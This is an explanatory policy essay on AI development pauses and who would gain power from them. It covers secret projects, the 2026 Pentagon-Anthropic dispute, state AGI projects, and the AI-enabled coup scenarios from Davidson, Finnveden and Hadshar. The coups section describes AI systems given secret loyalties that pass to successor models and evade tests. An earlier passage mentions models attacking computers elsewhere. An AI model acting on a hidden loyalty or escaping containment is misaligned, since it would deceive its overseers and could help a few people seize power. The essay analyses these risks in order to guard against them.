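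The owner of a secret AI system has much less reason to reveal it than someone doing secret work in biology, so biology is a misleading guide to how secret AI work would end. A hidden AI system can earn money, find software flaws and improve its successors while nobody outside knows it exists. He Jiankui, by contrast, wanted recognition, and he could get it only by revealing what he had done. A biological weapon gives its owner little until he uses it or threatens to.

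Secret AI work would also have to be discovered sooner. Biopreparat operated for 14 years before Pasechnik defected and exposed it. A developer whose AI is speeding up its own research might need only a year or two of secret work to gain a decisive lead, and discovering the work after that would be too late.

In other ways, secret AI work is easier to detect. Biopreparat could hide in factories that looked like any other drug plant, whereas 29,000 chips in a new building use so much power that satellites can spot the equipment needed to cool them. Misbehaving models may also reveal a project by attacking computers elsewhere, much as the escaped spores revealed the work at Sverdlovsk. But this would not expose a project that contained its models well, and a careful cheat would probably put the most effort into containment.

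The greatest difference may be how many people know about the work. The Soviet programme needed thousands of scientists, and one of them eventually left. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to reveal it.

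## Which governments and companies would gain power from a pause

Even if nobody cheated, a pause would shift power from the organisations its rules stopped to those still free to work.

| Kind of pause | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| One company stops | Its closest rivals, which can also hire its researchers | The company and its investors |
| All American companies stop | Chinese developers and the Chinese government, if they catch up in time | The leading American developers, and the US government |
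| A checked global halt on private work, with state projects exempt | The American and Chinese governments, and the people who run their projects | Private developers, and countries without the chips for a project of their own |
| A checked global halt on everyone | The governments that run the inspections and, for a while, the companies with the best existing models | Chip makers, newcomers, and investors who paid for growth |

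If one company or country stops, those that keep working gain power. But a follower that only catches up ends the leader's advantage without gaining one of its own, so power becomes more concentrated only if the follower then pulls well ahead.

A halt that exempts state projects best fits the sceptics' second claim. Private researchers would be looking for work, and many of their employers' chips would be idle. The five largest American developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. With a tenth of those, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a government could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about 47 days, and the halt would bar every company from matching it.

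A halt that applies to everyone rules out that kind of project, but someone still has to decide who may keep chips together. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give the United States and China each a veto over those decisions.

### How safety rules could give a state sole control

A government could gain sole control of frontier AI through rules that each look reasonable. Suppose it requires a licence for large training runs. It can then refuse some companies or impose conditions on others. Its inspectors see every company's training methods, so officials eventually know more about frontier AI than any single developer. If the law also exempts military and intelligence work, the government can use what it has learned in its own project while the companies are paused. Such exemptions are common. The European Union's AI law, for example, does not apply to military uses.

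The United States already has a mild, voluntary version of some of this. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides, and developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework that officials completed in August would also limit access to the model for a company's own employees during the review.

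That restriction serves safety by stopping a company from using an untested model internally. It also means officials could have access to a model while most of the people who built it do not. A voluntary thirty-day review gives the government little lasting advantage, but a compulsory review with no time limit would give it much more.

The Internet Governance Project argues that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". This overstates what inspectors would need at first, because ordinary computers are useless for frontier training. But the claim becomes more accurate the longer a pause lasts, because better methods let ever smaller clusters break the limit.

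The same group points to encryption. The US government classified it as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own surveillance. It failed, and anyone with a phone now uses strong encryption. But a government would find it easier to keep frontier AI to itself, because frontier AI needs more than the mathematics and ordinary computer that encryption requires.

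### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far a company can limit government use of its AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses".

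Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply, which would treat the company as essential to national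 security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

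On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The court applied a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to stop it working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever.

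Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

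The government has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Unlike Amodei, a president can be voted out of office. But this argument supports hiring a different supplier much better than barring thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

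Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because it had other customers, enough money for years of litigation, and something the Pentagon wanted. If a pause stopped private companies but not a state project, that project would soon have the best models. The government would then have no supplier that could refuse it, and no contract for a judge to examine. Such a pause would remove one of the few current checks on military AI.

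### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people want a state AI project without a pause. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used its *2024 Report to Congress* to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI before anyone else. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a government could set up such a project by nationalising the companies, starting an independent state laboratory, or partnering with private developers. It also gives an argument for centralising: if advanced AI brought enough military and economic power, a state that did not control it might lose its monopoly on violence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government could take direct control of all the work without formally nationalising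 any company, with much the same result. It warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies.

Although the commission proposes a race rather than a pause, a halt on private work would solve most of a state project's practical problems. The project would no longer have to outbid companies for researchers and chips, and it would have no domestic competitor. A government that wanted such a project would have a selfish reason to support a pause that exempted its own project.

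Nationalizing AI companies has supporters on the left too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues against leaving it to oligarchs. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes calls for central management in the name of safety, which he says come with every major technological revolution.

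Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. One weakness of the comparison is that the Manhattan Project took no business away from private companies, because nobody was selling atomic bombs in 1942. A state AI project would take over or compete with an industry that serves more than a billion people, and whoever ran the project would gain influence over all of them.

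Research on whether to centralise AGI development is inconclusive. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares a single project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* Its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it describes this as very uncertain.

Several countries could also share one project, so that no single government controlled the result. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours this as the most desirable feasible arrangement. It also raises concerns about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the risk that power would become more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. Sharing control among governments does not help much if one country hosts the computers and could seize them.

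### How a few people could use AI to take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people who control AI could use it to take over a country. It starts from the observation that anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work removes the need to persuade them.

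Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In one, a leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems openly loyal to that leader instead of the law. Heads of state are best placed to do this because they already command the institutions that would adopt the systems.

Someone might also give AI systems a secret loyalty. The systems would appear to serve the army or the government until the plotter needed them. Once AI does most AI research, a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, and tests might not reveal it. Somebody senior at an AI company is more likely to take this route.

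Lastly, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. They could use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems, as if they had a very large staff of experts who never leaked information. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and start using it for personal ends.

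The coups report recommends several safeguards:

- developers and governments should adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and train AI systems to refuse to help;
- independent experts should check models for secret loyalties, and companies should secure them against tampering by insiders;
- developers should share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies and disclose what their models can do;
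- armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier;
- governments should avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and should build in checks on its leaders if they do.

A pause that exempts state work goes against the last three at once, because it leaves one project per country, with a small staff and a legal reason for secrecy. A halt that applies to everyone is far better by this standard, provided it works, because nobody gains the exclusive capability.

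If companies stop releasing new models but keep training them, the gap between what insiders and everyone else can use grows every month. Anthropic's decision in November to hold back general release has this side effect, although it also delayed training, and evaluators inside the company can see some of what Anthropic does with unreleased models.

The Pentagon dispute complicates the first safeguard. If a developer trains a military model to refuse to help with a coup, the model will sometimes deny a function that somebody in authority wants. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the developer's good motive would be no defence. A contract for "all lawful uses" would not require the model to help with a coup, because a coup is unlawful. But the people giving the orders would say the orders were lawful, and the model or its developer would have to disagree.

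The report is better evidence about which arrangements are dangerous than about how likely a coup is. Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, and today's AI could not replace an army. The scenarios also depend on other people reacting slowly, but rival companies, foreign governments and other branches of the state would all have their own AI unless a pause or a long lead had deprived them of it.

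### How a pause could fix the present ranking

Established companies could gain from a pause just by continuing to sell their current models, since nobody would be allowed to launch a better one. They own or rent most AI chips, which they could use to serve more customers at a lower price. They also have the staff and contacts to help write the rules.

Whether a pause protects the leader depends on what it forbids. Suppose one company is six months behind the leader and a newcomer is 18 months behind. If nobody may go beyond the leader's present level for a year, the closer company catches up and the newcomer ends the year only six months behind. The leader can then no longer charge more for a better model. If nobody may advance at all, or if everybody slows to half speed, the gaps stay at six and 18 months.

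A freeze or an equal slowdown for every company therefore favors the leader, while a ceiling favors its followers by letting them catch up. A ceiling has a drawback for safety, though, because the formal models predict that companies race hardest when they are evenly matched.

Rules can also favour large companies because complying with them costs every company about the same amount. If audits and security reviews cost $30 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $30 billion in revenue, but 30% at a company with $100 million. The smaller company may give up on frontier models.

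### Smaller developers and the August framework

Smaller developers made complaints of this kind about the federal review framework of August 2026. The White House presented it on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to take part. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and the public does not know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful ones. Nolan reports, citing a person familiar with the briefing, that only a handful of companies attended.

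Semafor pointed out on the day of the meeting that companies that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to a framework they had not read. Developers of open-weight models also worried that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", because the framework appears to leave open-weight models out. Thierer called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", though developers can legally ignore it.

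The exemption could equally help those developers, since they face fewer obstacles as they try to catch up. It also lets Chinese open-weight models, which worry US officials most, escape review. Nobody can tell which effect will be larger while the terms remain secret. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a rival bill, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews where people can see and question them.

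Critics call such rules regulatory capture, meaning that an industry comes to control the officials or rules that are supposed to restrain it. The August framework is a doubtful example. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting either, so they cannot have written the final text. But people expected it to resemble evaluations that were already under way, which would require little change from the companies already following that practice.

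### Should Amodei set the pace?

Karpf argues that Amodei's plan for pacing amounts to regulatory capture. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise any part that gets in its way. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the new costs would fall on its rivals.

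Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn that much, the money comes from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic, but if they earn a fifth of it, the good ones will soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He would prefer regulators to use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive about harm from AI products.

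Karpf makes a good point about salaries, which a public body could largely address by paying evaluators from a levy on all developers. The claim that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic is harder to defend. The six-week training delay applied only to Anthropic. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before using new models for research would hurt Anthropic more than most other developers, if Mowshowitz is right that self-improvement is its core business plan.

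Defenders of a pause reply that leaders give up the most by stopping. A newcomer with no revenue has much less to lose than Anthropic, whose investors are paying for fast growth. If a pause favored the leader, OpenAI should have welcomed the one proposed in March 2023, when it had the best model. But that pause would have applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI's followers could have kept catching up. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to sign.

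The same reasoning applies to the leaders' proposals in 2026. The leaders supported common standards and a slower pace for everyone, which would roughly preserve the ranking, and none of them offered to wait while others caught up. This means someone else should choose the form of the limit, even if the leaders' fears are sincere.

### Would a race concentrate power more?

Supporters of slowing down argue that power would concentrate without a pause, whereas opponents of a pause often assume it would stay dispersed. AI now speeds up AI research, so the developer with the best model improves fastest. If this feedback becomes strong enough, one developer could get so far ahead that nobody else would have meaningful power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which whoever builds AGI first would decide the world's future. That developer could choose to give power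 back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

Such a lead might also last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could help a regime stay in power indefinitely. AI supporters, unlike human ones, could remain permanently loyal, and better surveillance and lie detection would expose opponents early.

A lead of the same number of months can become more dangerous as AI progress speeds up. Suppose a follower reaches each capability level three months after the leader. The table shows how much longer the tasks the leader's AI can complete are than the follower's at different speeds of progress. METR estimates that this task length currently doubles every 3.6 months.

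| Time for task length to double | Leader's tasks compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 1.3 times as long |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times as long |
| 1 month | 8 times as long |
| 2 weeks | About 90 times as long |

At the present speed of AI progress, a three-month lead is a commercial advantage. If progress became several times faster, the same lead might let a developer overwhelm a rival's defences. A slowdown shrinks the difference in ability between developers, even if their order stays the same. This is the best reason to think that a slowdown could spread power instead of concentrating it, but it depends on the slowdown applying to state projects too.

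The evidence so far is mixed. Between 2023 and 2026, the race produced more strong competitors. OpenAI was the sole leader when it released GPT-4, but Anthropic had caught up by October 2026. But people did nearly all the research for most of that time, so the period is weak evidence about a race in which AI does the research.

More recent signs fit the argument better. Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to be speeding up, and they are well ahead of everyone else. If the feedback helps whoever is ahead, it has so far helped two companies instead of one. A few months of data are too little to tell whether their lead will keep growing, but it is more likely to grow if they keep withholding new models and research methods, because rivals then have less to copy.

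An unrestrained race might not leave a company in charge for long, either. A government that saw one developer gaining a large lead would have strong reason to take control of it, and Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act even when Anthropic's lead was small. The race could then end with a single state project, much like a pause that exempted one, but there would have been no time to agree on inspections or limits on what the project could do.
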